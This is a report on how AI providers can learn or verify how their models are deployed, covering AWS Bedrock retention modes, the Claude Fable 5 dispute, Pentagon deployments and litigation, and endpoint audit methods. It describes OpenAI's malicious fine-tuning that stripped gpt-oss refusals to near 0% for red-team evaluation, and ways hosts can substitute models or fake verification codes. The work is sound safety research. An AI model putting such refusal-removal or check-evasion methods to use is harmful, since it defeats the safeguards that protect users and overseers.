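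A request can also pass through more than one intermediary. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* quotes an engineer at the routing service OpenRouter saying that the company uses the platform. A deployer's request might therefore go through OpenRouter and AWS before it reaches Anthropic.

New features usually reach Claude Platform on the same day as the direct API, whereas Bedrock follows AWS's own release schedule. Anthropic nevertheless recommends Bedrock to organisations that need AWS to be the only company processing their data, or that must meet US government security standards such as FedRAMP High.

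### Microsoft, Google and OpenAI's models on Bedrock

Anthropic's *Feature availability*, a guide to its coding tool Claude Code, lists Microsoft Foundry as operated by Anthropic and Google Cloud's Agent Platform as operated by Google. In this respect, Foundry resembles Claude Platform on AWS, and Google's service resembles Bedrock. "Claude on Google Cloud" is ambiguous because it could mean either Google's service or the Anthropic-managed version mentioned earlier, which Anthropic also lists.

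In an April post on Microsoft's support forum, *Clarification Need*, Meyer (2026) asked what data Anthropic keeps when a customer uses Claude through Microsoft's Foundry. A Microsoft moderator replied that Anthropic processes prompts and answers on its own infrastructure, while Microsoft handles identity, billing and the API. The moderator said public documents gave no exact retention period and warned against assuming that Anthropic keeps nothing.

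According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, published in June, Foundry customers set data retention separately for each subscription to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The strongest Claude models require retention, so a company with zero data retention needs a second subscription to use them. Customers of Google's Agent Platform also have to turn retention on for these models, but the stored text stays in their Google Cloud environment.

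Amazon also sells OpenAI's models on Bedrock. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps requests and answers for up to 30 days if a classifier flags them, and analyses them automatically, but does not share them with OpenAI. This policy covers every OpenAI model on Bedrock except four with public weights, and eligible customers can ask AWS to keep nothing.

| Service | Who runs the model | Who stores prompts | Who reviews flagged content | What reaches the provider |
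|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Full requests and answers |
| Claude on Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic may; public details are incomplete | Unspecified for Foundry | Full requests and answers |
| Claude on Google's Agent Platform | Google | For the strongest models, text stays in the customer's Google Cloud environment | Unspecified | Unspecified |
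| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 on Bedrock | AWS | AWS, for up to 30 days | AWS | Usage data without prompts or answers |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock | AWS | Nobody | Nobody, since AWS stores no text | Usage data without prompts or answers |
| OpenAI models on Bedrock | AWS | AWS, for up to 30 days if flagged | AWS's automated systems | AWS may send usage data, without prompts or answers |

As an exception to the Bedrock rows, AWS may store and review images in which it detects apparent child sexual abuse material, whichever model the customer uses.

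The customer's software can also send information directly to the provider. For example, Claude Code can report errors and usage statistics to Anthropic even when a cloud company runs the model. Anthropic turns this reporting off by default on all four cloud services, so the reports are poor evidence about deployments in general.

In a newer arrangement, regulated companies can run Claude inside their own data centres through a product called AWS AI Factories, as Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) announced on 2 December. For a safety case, Anthropic would need to establish who operates the software at such a site and who can change it.

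### How Bedrock's retention modes work

Bedrock customers choose a retention mode, which records how much storage and review they permit. AWS's *Data retention* ranks four modes from the least to the most permissive:

1. `none`: AWS does not write prompts or answers to lasting storage.
2. `default`: AWS follows the model's own retention policy, and the provider does not receive the text.
3. `aws_review`: AWS may keep the text and review it inside its own systems.
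4. `provider_data_share`: the customer permits AWS to share the text with the provider. AWS now calls this mode "legacy" and handles the data in the same way as under `aws_review`.

Each model has an `allowed_modes` list, which for Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 contains only the last two modes. If the customer's mode is stricter than the model allows, Bedrock blocks the request. One of Bedrock's two web endpoints shows the model as "unavailable", and the other returns an error.

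An airline might set its whole account to `none`. A booking assistant running on Claude Opus 4.8 would work, because that model accepts `none`. If an engineer then switched the assistant to Claude Fable 5.2, Bedrock would reject its requests. The airline could keep the account at `none` and set only that project to `aws_review`, because a project's setting overrides the account's. Only the newer of the two endpoints supports projects. A company-wide policy can stop engineers from making such a change on their own.

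Even in the more permissive mode, AWS would not keep requests that the same project sent to Opus 4.8, because that model does not need retention. To know what happens to its data, a customer therefore has to check each model's list as well as its own setting. The lists can also change. In June, AWS gave Opus 4.8 as an example of a model whose data it retained.

This design lets a provider impose a condition without seeing any customer's data. Anthropic requires retention and human review for its Fable models, and AWS refuses requests from customers that have not accepted these conditions. Anthropic can therefore know that the airline agreed without reading its prompts. But AWS controls the setting on Anthropic's behalf, so Anthropic has to trust AWS to apply the list correctly, store the text and carry out the reviews, with no independent proof that it does.

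AWS's description of the reviews also leaves some doubt about how much they cover. According to its retention page, AWS may review any request to a Fable model, but its abuse-detection page limits human review to text that a classifier flags. Anyone making a safety case that relies on human review would need to say which rule applies and how much flagged text a person reads. They would also need to allow for customers of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a programme that lets companies keep prompts and answers on their own servers, according to *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026).

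Bedrock's modes cover only retention and review, but a similar check could enforce other deployment assumptions. For example, AWS could reject any request that sets the temperature above 0.7 or does not use an approved filter. The provider would set these rules, and AWS would apply them before running the model.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

The current rules result from a dispute that began on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Until then, AWS had told Bedrock customers that it did not share their prompts with model providers. In its launch post, AWS told customers they had to choose `provider_data_share` before using Fable 5 and warned that once they opted in, "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary".

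The June version of AWS's *Data retention* also described prompts and answers as shared with Anthropic, which would keep them for up to 30 days. Bedrock enforced the requirement. Classmethod, a Japanese reseller of Anthropic's products, published a test, *I Found That Claude Fable 5 Can Now Be Called via Bedrock*, in which AWS's system marked Fable 5 as unavailable and listed `provider_data_share` as the only accepted mode.

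Anthropic's June guidance, by contrast, said that retained data on Bedrock would stay in the customer's AWS environment. Securosis, a security research firm, suggested that both companies' accounts could be true if AWS stored the text and Anthropic's classifiers and reviewers read it there. AWS's contract wording was closer to AWS's account. On 10 June, ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks companies' terms of service, recorded new wording that required customers of certain Anthropic models to consent to AWS transferring their content and metadata to Anthropic for abuse detection.

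The first release lasted three days. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*, AWS announced on 12 June that Anthropic had asked it to revoke all access to both models, citing a US government export control directive. By 1 September AWS was offering Fable 5 again, together with the new Fable 5.1.

The retention rules had changed by the time Fable 5.1 launched. AWS required the `aws_review` mode for it, in which Amazon's own staff carry out the human review, and said that the model did not require sharing data with Anthropic. Classmethod's *Claude Fable 5.1 Is Now Available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes a test at launch on an account that had been set to `provider_data_share` since 9 June. The account moved to `aws_review` on 1 September, after which the model answered normally.

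The contract changed at about the same time. ConductAtlas compared copies of AWS's terms from 21 August and 2 September and found that AWS had removed the sentence in which customers instructed it to transfer their content to Anthropic. IT Brief Australia reported in September that AWS called `aws_review` new and said it shared no customer data under the older mode. The policy had therefore changed publicly by the start of September, about two months before AWS's documentation covered Fable 5.2.

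It is unclear whether Anthropic received any prompts through Bedrock under the June policy. AWS's documents described the sharing as part of the service, and customers had to permit it, but this does not show that AWS sent any prompts. Anthropic's guidance suggests that AWS did not. AWS now says that it does not share content with providers "today", which leaves open what happened between June and August. A customer that used Fable 5 in those months and needs a definite answer, perhaps for a data protection regulator, would have to ask AWS for its records.

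Accounts that still use `provider_data_share` continue to work, though AWS recommends switching them to `aws_review`. The old setting records a broader permission than AWS currently uses, and a customer may want to remove that permission in case the policy changes again.

Even if the sharing worked as AWS described it, the June policy would have left Anthropic with an incomplete record. If Fable 5's classifiers declined a request as suspicious and the customer had Opus 4.8 retry it, AWS applied the data rules for Opus 4.8 and did not share that answer with Anthropic.

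### The customers' case and Anthropic's case

Chris Farris, the Securosis researcher who wrote the critique, argued that Bedrock was valuable because it was a neutral party between companies and model developers. Regulated businesses and European organisations had chosen it for that reason. If Anthropic could read their prompts, it would become a "sub-processor", another company that handles the customer's data. Customers would then have to amend contracts, update their records and reconsider their legal basis for each use of the model.

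InfoQ quoted Reddit comments from other customers who raised similar problems. One person in Germany called the change a "deal breaker". Another worked with health data. US law requires a contract for sharing such data, and this person had one with AWS but not with Anthropic. These few comments don't show how many customers objected.

Farris also worried that US authorities could use the CLOUD Act to demand data from Anthropic. This is a weaker argument against the change, because AWS is also an American company and already held the data. It is a stronger argument for European organisations to avoid both companies.

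AWS's rollout of the change was harder to defend. Farris complained that AWS had given security teams no warning and that anyone with a suitable access key could turn on sharing for a whole account. AWS logged some of these changes separately from ordinary Bedrock activity, so existing monitoring tools might miss them. According to Farris, AWS published instructions at launch for turning the feature on, but only later published instructions for blocking it across a company.

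Anthropic justified the retention requirement with the same argument it makes for its direct API, that some attacks become visible only when a program compares many requests. It applied the requirement on every platform that offered the models, because an attacker could have avoided a rule limited to Anthropic's own API by buying the same model through Bedrock. The company wanted the text for safety monitoring, which, as one commenter quoted by InfoQ pointed out, is different from training future models. That distinction addresses one concern about the policy, but sending regulated data to another company still creates legal problems.

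The `aws_review` mode meets most of both sides' demands. Customers' text stays inside AWS, and AWS can still search across many requests for patterns. Anthropic's argument requires somebody to do that search, and AWS may be able to do it just as well as Anthropic.

The arrangement still has drawbacks for Anthropic. Attackers can split their requests between Bedrock and Anthropic's own API, just as they can between Anthropic and OpenAI. AWS does not say on its retention page whether its reviewers tell Anthropic about new methods of attack. If they do not, Anthropic cannot use attacks made through Bedrock to improve its classifiers.

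AWS stores requests to Fable models and flagged requests to OpenAI's models. This may give it an advantage over the model providers, since it could in principle identify a Bedrock customer who splits an attack between the two. AWS does not state on its abuse-detection page whether its systems compare requests across providers' models.

### Temperature and other usage data

On Bedrock, the system prompt is part of the text AWS keeps from the provider. It is less clear whether AWS shares settings that contain no text, such as temperature. AWS's service terms, in a version archived by ConductAtlas, allow AWS to share information about a customer's use of a model with the model's provider, as long as it excludes the customer's content. AWS may also tell Anthropic which product labels appear in requests, so that Anthropic can see how much usage comes from products such as Claude Code.

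According to an older copy of Anthropic's terms for Bedrock, Anthropic receives usage data from AWS, such as notifications about volume, to understand how the service performs and to monitor compliance with its usage policy. These passages do not mention temperature, top-p or the list of tools. AWS might be free to share such settings, but a provider should not assume it receives them unless its own agreement with AWS says so.

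Summary figures could fill part of this gap. AWS could count how many of a customer's requests used a temperature above 0.7 and send the provider only the total. A report that 12 of 40,000 requests exceeded the limit would contain none of the customer's text, but the provider would learn from it that the assumption in its safety case was false.

### Checking the four clauses on Bedrock

Anthropic can check the example's four clauses on a provider-operated service much as it could on a direct API, but on Bedrock, AWS is the company that could check them.

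AWS operates the software that serves the model, so Anthropic relies on AWS to run snapshot M at the right numerical precision. AWS also receives the system prompt, which Anthropic does not, and could compare it with an approved version. AWS can also read the temperature in each request, whether or not it reports it.

As on a direct API, the output filter clause is the hardest to check, because nobody outside the airline can see a filter that runs on the airline's own machines. AWS can, however, tell whether a request used Guardrails, Bedrock's own content filters.

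## Self-hosted weights: what remains visible and what must be assumed

If the airline in the running example ran a model on its own servers, there would be no intermediary like AWS to check its settings. How the airline got the weights would mostly determine what the provider could still learn.

### Public weights

The publisher of a public model can often see its download count, but this number is a poor measure of how much the model is used. An airline could download the files once and copy them to a hundred servers. A testing system that fetches a fresh copy every night would add 365 downloads a year without serving any customers. Other people can also republish the weights elsewhere, and the publisher's count excludes downloads of those copies.

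The OpenAI study *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) notes that people have published "uncensored" versions of many open models, including R1 1776, which the search company Perplexity made from DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek has no direct way of knowing who runs that version or with what settings.

Companies also don't always disclose which open model a product uses. When the OpenAI researchers included Perplexity's Deep Research in their comparisons, they could describe it only as "implied" to be a version of DeepSeek R1, based on a news article and posts by Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas.

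A provider can also search the internet for servers that offer its model to anyone who connects. It can query such a server, but the operator can edit the model name the server returns. A search would miss the airline's model if only the booking software could reach it. Bug reports on public forums can be more informative because engineers sometimes paste in their settings, but these reports come only from people who had a problem and asked for help in public.

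None of this can show that a deployment does not exist, so Ansari treats local and open-weight deployment as a limit on what the survey's ratings cover.

### Licensed weights on a customer's premises

A provider that licenses closed weights to a customer knows who the customer is and can put conditions in the contract. For example, the contract might require an airline to report every quarter how many servers run the model and how many requests they handle.

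Suppose the airline reports four servers and two million requests. The provider learns that the deployment exists and roughly how large it is, but not what system prompt it uses or whether the airline left out a fifth server running a compressed copy. An auditor could inspect the configuration, but only as it stood on the day of the visit. Automatic reporting software would send information more often, but the airline controls the network and could block or alter the messages. Encrypting the weights so that they open only on approved machines could make unreported copies harder to run.

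Support requests give providers some of the missing information, usually after something has gone wrong. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model instead of one adapted for government. When Anthropic found out, it worked with its partners to fix the problem, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

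A self-hosting customer could report the same kind of problem. But complaints are a biased sample, because customers have more reason to report a model that refuses too much than one that refuses too little. The airline, for example, is unlikely to report that its output filter is off.

### Closed models inside classified networks

When a model runs in a classified network, the provider knows who the customer is but very little about how the customer uses the model. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to deploy models in the US government's classified networks. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has used a version of Claude called Claude Gov since March 2025.

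The Department gets Claude Gov through contractors and cloud companies, so it does not necessarily own the machines. For Anthropic, the result is much the same as self-hosting. Judge Rita Lin's order of 27 August 2026, in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Department, contains an unusually detailed public account of the arrangement. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence on these points:

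- Anthropic supplies the model to the Department or a main contractor, and cannot access, alter or shut it down after deployment.
- Anthropic cannot read the Department's prompts.
- A monitoring tool gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot block anything.
- A deployed model does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement.
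- The Department and cloud companies test each new model before approving it. Anthropic responds to their feedback but does not run or supervise the tests.

Anthropic's usage policy for the Department prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not technically enforce either restriction or directly see how the Department used Claude. It therefore relied on the Department's promise to comply, even though software inside the deployment was producing records that might have helped to check compliance.

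### What the Pentagon and Anthropic each argued

In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with data about Americans. After Anthropic rejected a final demand on 26 February 2026, the Department designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts.

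The Department argued that Anthropic had too much control over Claude. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote in a four-page memo that the company could disable the model or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also warned of hidden biases and backdoors. In a March filing quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*, the government repeated the warning that Anthropic could disable Claude. Lawfare describes a related concern that Anthropic had built undisclosed guardrails into its products to reflect its own moral views.

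Michael also accused Anthropic of seeking a role in approving operations. By his account, its leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its restrictions. Anthropic would have learned of some exceptional uses from such calls, but only if the Department chose to make them. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to restrict operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

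Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". By the time Lin ruled, the government had retreated from its claim about access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. By then it argued only that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin ruled for the company and set aside one designation.

A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. In the majority opinion, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas responded to the point about a kill switch by considering future models. He wrote that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Department cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". He had made a similar argument at a hearing in May, saying that AI three months later would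 be totally different from the AI then in use, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority also took seriously the possibility that overly constrained models might shut down and cause a military operation to fail. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deliberate, deceptive sabotage and not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still ongoing in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

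The two rulings are compatible on the technical facts. Anthropic cannot change a copy of Claude that the Department already has, but it decides how to train the next one. Lin noted that the Department tests each new model and controls when to deploy it. That is a substantial safeguard, though tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations. The Department's complaint reversed the provider's usual problem, because here the customer depended on something it could not fully inspect.

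The case also shows that asking how a model is used can lead a customer to distrust the provider. Michael's memo cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny, media reports in the court record said Anthropic had raised concerns with the contractor Palantir about the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Since Anthropic could not read the prompts, any knowledge of the operation must have come from elsewhere. Amodei told the Department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but the Department still cited the question as a reason to distrust the company.

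### OpenAI's terms with the Pentagon

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Department on 27 February, the day after Anthropic's refusal. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the company will keep its models in the cloud and run the safety systems around them itself. It contrasts this with other companies that had relied mainly on usage policies in national security work.

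| | Claude Gov, from Lin's order | OpenAI's stated terms |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Systems run by the Department or its partners | Cloud only, with no models on devices in the field |
| Monitoring | Risk scores that Anthropic cannot read | Classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates |
| Control after deployment | None over the deployed model | Full discretion over the safety systems |
| Company staff | Respond to feedback and requests | Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances take part |
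| Limits on use | A contract that Anthropic cannot enforce technically | A contract, supported by the classifiers and staff |

If the arrangement works as OpenAI describes, it is closer to a direct API than to self-hosting. OpenAI said it could independently verify that the Department was respecting the company's "red lines", which rule out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes automated decisions and directing autonomous weapons.

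The published evidence does not fully support that claim. The contract passages OpenAI quotes cover what the Department may do with the models but omit the terms on running classifiers. OpenAI also does not explain how much of a classified prompt its staff can read. A clause added in March bars the Department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. A classifier might flag a request to match names against location records, but it would be unlikely to show why an analyst had made the request.

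Amodei was far more critical, calling the safety layer that OpenAI and the Department had reportedly agreed on "safety theater" in an internal memo reported by The Information and described in Lin's order. He was writing about a competitor just after losing the Department's business, so his judgement needs independent support too. Ansari gives a more general reason for caution, finding that none of the twenty mechanisms in the survey was adequate against a highly capable state that was itself the deployer.

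OpenAI's terms would also give it more continuing technical control than Anthropic had, which is hard to reconcile with the Department's argument that Anthropic's control was dangerous. According to the appeals court, the Department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that the Department considered essential. OpenAI's contract permits "all lawful purposes" and states the agreed limits alongside that phrase.

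### Assuming the worst configuration

A provider that cannot see a deployment can instead assume that the deployer has chosen the most dangerous configuration possible, and test that. Let *C* be the set of all configurations a deployer could create, including altered copies of the weights, and let *R*(*c*) be the risk from configuration *c*. If *t* is the highest acceptable risk, every deployment is acceptable when

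max *R*(*c*) ≤ *t*, for all *c* in *C*

The provider then does not need to know which configuration anyone is using. But nobody can test all of *C*. Testers measure the most dangerous version they manage to build, and a more skilled attacker might build a more dangerous one, so the strength of the argument depends on how well the testers tried to make the model dangerous.

For open weights, that attempt has to include **fine-tuning**, or training an existing model further. Testing how often the released model refuses harmful requests reveals little about a copy that someone has trained not to refuse. Fine-tuning can remove safeguards inside the model, as Ansari notes. Controls on an outside platform can survive fine-tuning, but a self-hosting deployer does not need such a platform.

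### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released two models with public weights, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues used a method they call malicious fine-tuning to try to make the larger model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing time who could not train a comparable model from scratch.

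They first removed the model's refusals by using reinforcement learning to reward answers that complied with unsafe requests. The refusal rate on such requests fell to nearly 0%, and the model could keep its performance on general benchmarks.

For biology, the researchers also trained gpt-oss to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, including laboratory protocols in which OpenAI's o3 model had planted errors for gpt-oss to find. For cybersecurity, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Gpt-oss could run commands and browse the web, but the researchers blocked sites that contained solutions.

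The researchers compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below the "High" capability level in its safety framework. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. If the altered gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, it should also be below that level. For the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 that did not refuse, so that refusals would not make it look less capable.

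OpenAI compared gpt-oss with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, because releasing a model adds less risk if attackers can already download one that is just as capable.

| Tests | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point higher on one test, lower on the other three | Generally the most capable |
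| Biology tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit | Similar on average | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |
| Cybersecurity tests | Lower | Not compared |

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Cybersecurity training made little difference, partly because the original model had never refused those tasks. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero without hints.

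Repeated attempts would help an attacker here, as they do with jailbreaks. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching downloaded code for flaws, but making them on a live system would risk detection.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach High capability in either field. The results contributed to the decision to release the original model.

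### What the gpt-oss argument covers

The argument's main strength is that it does not depend on deployers behaving well. OpenAI has already tested a version with almost no refusals, so it does not need to know whether someone has changed the system prompt or removed a filter.

It is less clear how much room for error this leaves. OpenAI was already treating another of its models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. The altered gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests, but the comparison does not show how far o3 was below the threshold. If the gap was small, a modest improvement in an attacker's methods could bring the altered model up to the threshold.

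Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the model for several reasons. Their specialist training data was limited, and they used fairly simple software to help the model plan and act. OpenAI had also filtered some dangerous biology from the original training data, and the researchers did not try putting it back. Most of their tests used harmless stand-ins for the steps in an attack.

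The comparison with other open models has a different bias. The researchers did not maliciously fine-tune those models, so they probably understated what an attacker could do with them, which makes the added risk from gpt-oss look larger than it was. But judging each release only by the risk it adds could let a series of small increases eventually produce a very dangerous open model, so the researchers recommend considering the absolute level of risk too.

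The argument is also limited to biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI left out self-improvement, the third category in its framework, because it considered the model far from High capability there. Assessing the risk of fraud, harassment or bad medical advice would take separate evidence, and a model can cause those harms without approaching High capability.

The conclusion applies to one model, tested with the methods of August 2025. OpenAI cannot recall copies of the weights, so people can keep fine-tuning them as methods improve. A stronger open model would need its own test. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach High capability if progress continued at a similar pace. This argument would then no longer support a release. They suggest research into models that resist harmful fine-tuning, and stronger defences in society.

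### The four clauses when the airline runs the model

Under a licence, all four clauses of the example become promises by the airline. With public weights there may be no promise, because the provider may never have dealt with the airline. In that case, the provider cannot rely on any of the clauses and has to show that the model is safe enough without them.

| Clause | What the provider knows | What it would need to show instead |
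|---|---|---|
| Snapshot M | Which files it supplied, but not which ones are running | Compressed and fine-tuned copies are safe enough |
| Approved system prompt | What the airline agreed to use | Any prompt, or none, is safe enough |
| Temperature of 0.7 or lower | What the airline agreed to set | Any temperature is safe enough |
| Output filter on | What the airline agreed to run | Unfiltered answers are safe enough |

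The provider would have to test these changes together, because a compressed copy without a filter might be unsafe even if either change alone was acceptable.

Whether the safety case holds without any of the clauses depends on the harm it addresses. A claim that the booking assistant cannot give novices meaningful help with a biological weapon could still hold, if the provider has tested the model's capabilities as thoroughly as OpenAI tried to. A claim that the assistant will not reveal one passenger's itinerary to another would not hold, because it depends on the tools, the prompt and the filter. Even a weak model can repeat an itinerary if the airline's software gives it access. The provider can require the airline to protect that information, but only the airline can see whether the protections are on, so it would have to make that part of the safety case itself.

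## Testing a deployment from outside

A provider that cannot inspect a deployment may still be able to send it questions and check the answers for signs of a wrong configuration. For example, Anthropic could open an ordinary Bedrock account and compare Claude's answers there with answers from the same model on its own machines. Most research on such tests concerns customers who suspect a hosting company of running a cheaper model than it advertises. A provider can use the same methods, and has an advantage over most customers because it holds the weights and knows the right configuration.

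### Comparing two sets of answers

One answer proves little, since a model at a normal temperature can answer the same question differently each time. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, instead compared two sets of answers to see whether one configuration could plausibly have produced both. Their test has six steps:

1. Run the correct model and collect reference answers. Gao and colleagues mostly used 25 prompts, each asking for the continuation of a short Wikipedia passage, with about ten answers per prompt.
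2. Send the same prompts with the same settings to the endpoint (the address where a service accepts requests), and collect the same number of answers.
3. Measure how similar any two answers to a prompt are by counting the positions where they have the same character. "Cat sat" and "cat ran" match at five positions out of seven.
4. Combine the average similarities into a distance, *D*.
5. Calculate *D* many times for pairs of sets that both come from the reference model, to learn how large it gets by chance.
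6. Reject the endpoint if fewer than 5% of those chance values are as large as the one measured in step 4.

The distance is

*D* = *S*(reference, reference) + *S*(endpoint, endpoint) − 2 × *S*(reference, endpoint)

where *S* is the average similarity between answers from the two sets named. Suppose answers match at 30% of positions within the reference set, 34% within the endpoint's set and 29% between the two. Then *D* is 0.30 + 0.34 − 0.58, or 0.06. If the endpoint ran the right configuration, its answers would resemble the reference answers as closely as they resemble each other, and *D* would be close to zero.

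Counting matching positions is crude, because one extra letter early in an answer shifts everything after it, but it needed fewer samples than the more elaborate measures the researchers tried. In simulations, the test detected quantized and watermarked copies of models with a median probability of 77.4%, though it was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from full precision. At the 5% threshold, it also wrongly rejects about one correct endpoint in twenty.

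### What audits of commercial endpoints found

In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that served Meta's Llama models, with a stricter threshold of 1%. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights Meta had published: all four at Perplexity, three at Amazon Bedrock, two at Groq and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Each audit cost less than a dollar in API fees.

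The test shows that an endpoint differs, but not why or whether the difference is harmful. A pass is also weak evidence that an endpoint is unmodified. Together AI said at the time that it used quantization, yet its endpoints passed every test. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI. The paper discloses this and states that the company did not see the results before publication.

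A later audit, *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the official service is unavailable. Between September and December 2025, the researchers tested 24 endpoints at three of these services with LLMmap, a program that asks a model a set of questions and compares its answers with those of known models to find the closest match. Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised.

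Errors in the method cannot explain most of those failures. When the researchers set up their own endpoints, LLMmap wrongly rejected correct ones 3% of the time, which would produce fewer than one false alarm among 24. It is less certain which models the services were really running. At two of them, LLMmap identified the supposed GPT-5 as GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but the served model's accuracy on a difficult mathematics contest was only about 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5's. That is surprisingly good for a model with 9 billion parameters, so LLMmap may have detected a substitution but misidentified the substitute. The study excluded official resale through clouds such as Bedrock, so the 45.83% figure is weak evidence about it.

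### Tests that use token probabilities or hidden states

Some APIs return the probability of each token along with the text, which gives a tester much more information per answer. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly ask an endpoint for a single token and compare the average probabilities with earlier ones. Their method can detect one step of fine-tuning and costs about a thousandth as much as earlier tests, so a provider could afford to run it continuously. But it only works if the endpoint returns the probabilities. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that in March 2025 OpenAI's API offered them for up to 20 tokens at each position, while Anthropic's API and Bedrock offered none.

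*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) offers an alternative for testers who have only text from the endpoint but can run the correct model locally. For each prompt, the tester takes one answer from the endpoint and ranks it among many answers from the local model by how well the local model predicts each answer's words. If the two configurations are the same, the endpoint's answers should be spread evenly through the rankings. A cluster at one end suggests a different configuration.

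*SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the model's **hidden states**, the intermediate numbers it calculates while reading a prompt. The host compresses these numbers into a short code and returns it with the answer. The user's software then checks the code against a label that depends on the prompt and on a secret the host does not know. If the check did not use a secret, a host could fake a valid code 99.9% of the time without running any language model.

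SVIP needs the host's cooperation. Its experiments only replaced models of 13 to 70 billion parameters with models of up to 7 billion, so they do not show that the method would detect a quantized copy of the right model. The code comes from the model's processing of the prompt, so it also does not show what temperature the host used to generate the answer.

### Re-running an answer with the same seed

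To check the sampling settings too, a tester can re-run the endpoint's answers. Much of the software that serves language models picks each token by adding a random number to every token's score and choosing the highest total:

*z*ᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ

Here *g*ᵢ is the random number, and *z*ᵢ and *T* are the score and temperature from the formula described earlier. If the random numbers have a suitable distribution, a given token is equally likely to be chosen under either method. The random numbers come from a generator that always produces the same sequence from the same starting value, known as the **seed**, so a tester who knows the seed can work out which token the correct configuration would have chosen.

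Suppose the sampler picks the token with the highest total, where each total is the token's score plus the temperature times its random number. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0 and random numbers of 0.1, 1.4 and 0.3, their totals at a temperature of 1 are 2.1, 2.4 and 0.3, so the sampler picks the second token. At 0.7 the totals are 2.07, 1.98 and 0.21, so it picks the first. If the endpoint's stated temperature was 0.7 but it returned the second token, the tester would have slight evidence that the stated temperature was false.

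*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) averages such evidence over many tokens because different chips round their calculations differently. Even an honest host therefore sometimes returns a different token than expected, although more than 98% of tokens normally match. The paper measures success by AUC, the chance that a batch from a wrong configuration looks more suspicious than a batch from a correct one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). For 4-bit quantization, AUC passed 0.999 within 300 tokens. Detecting an 8-bit key–value cache usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

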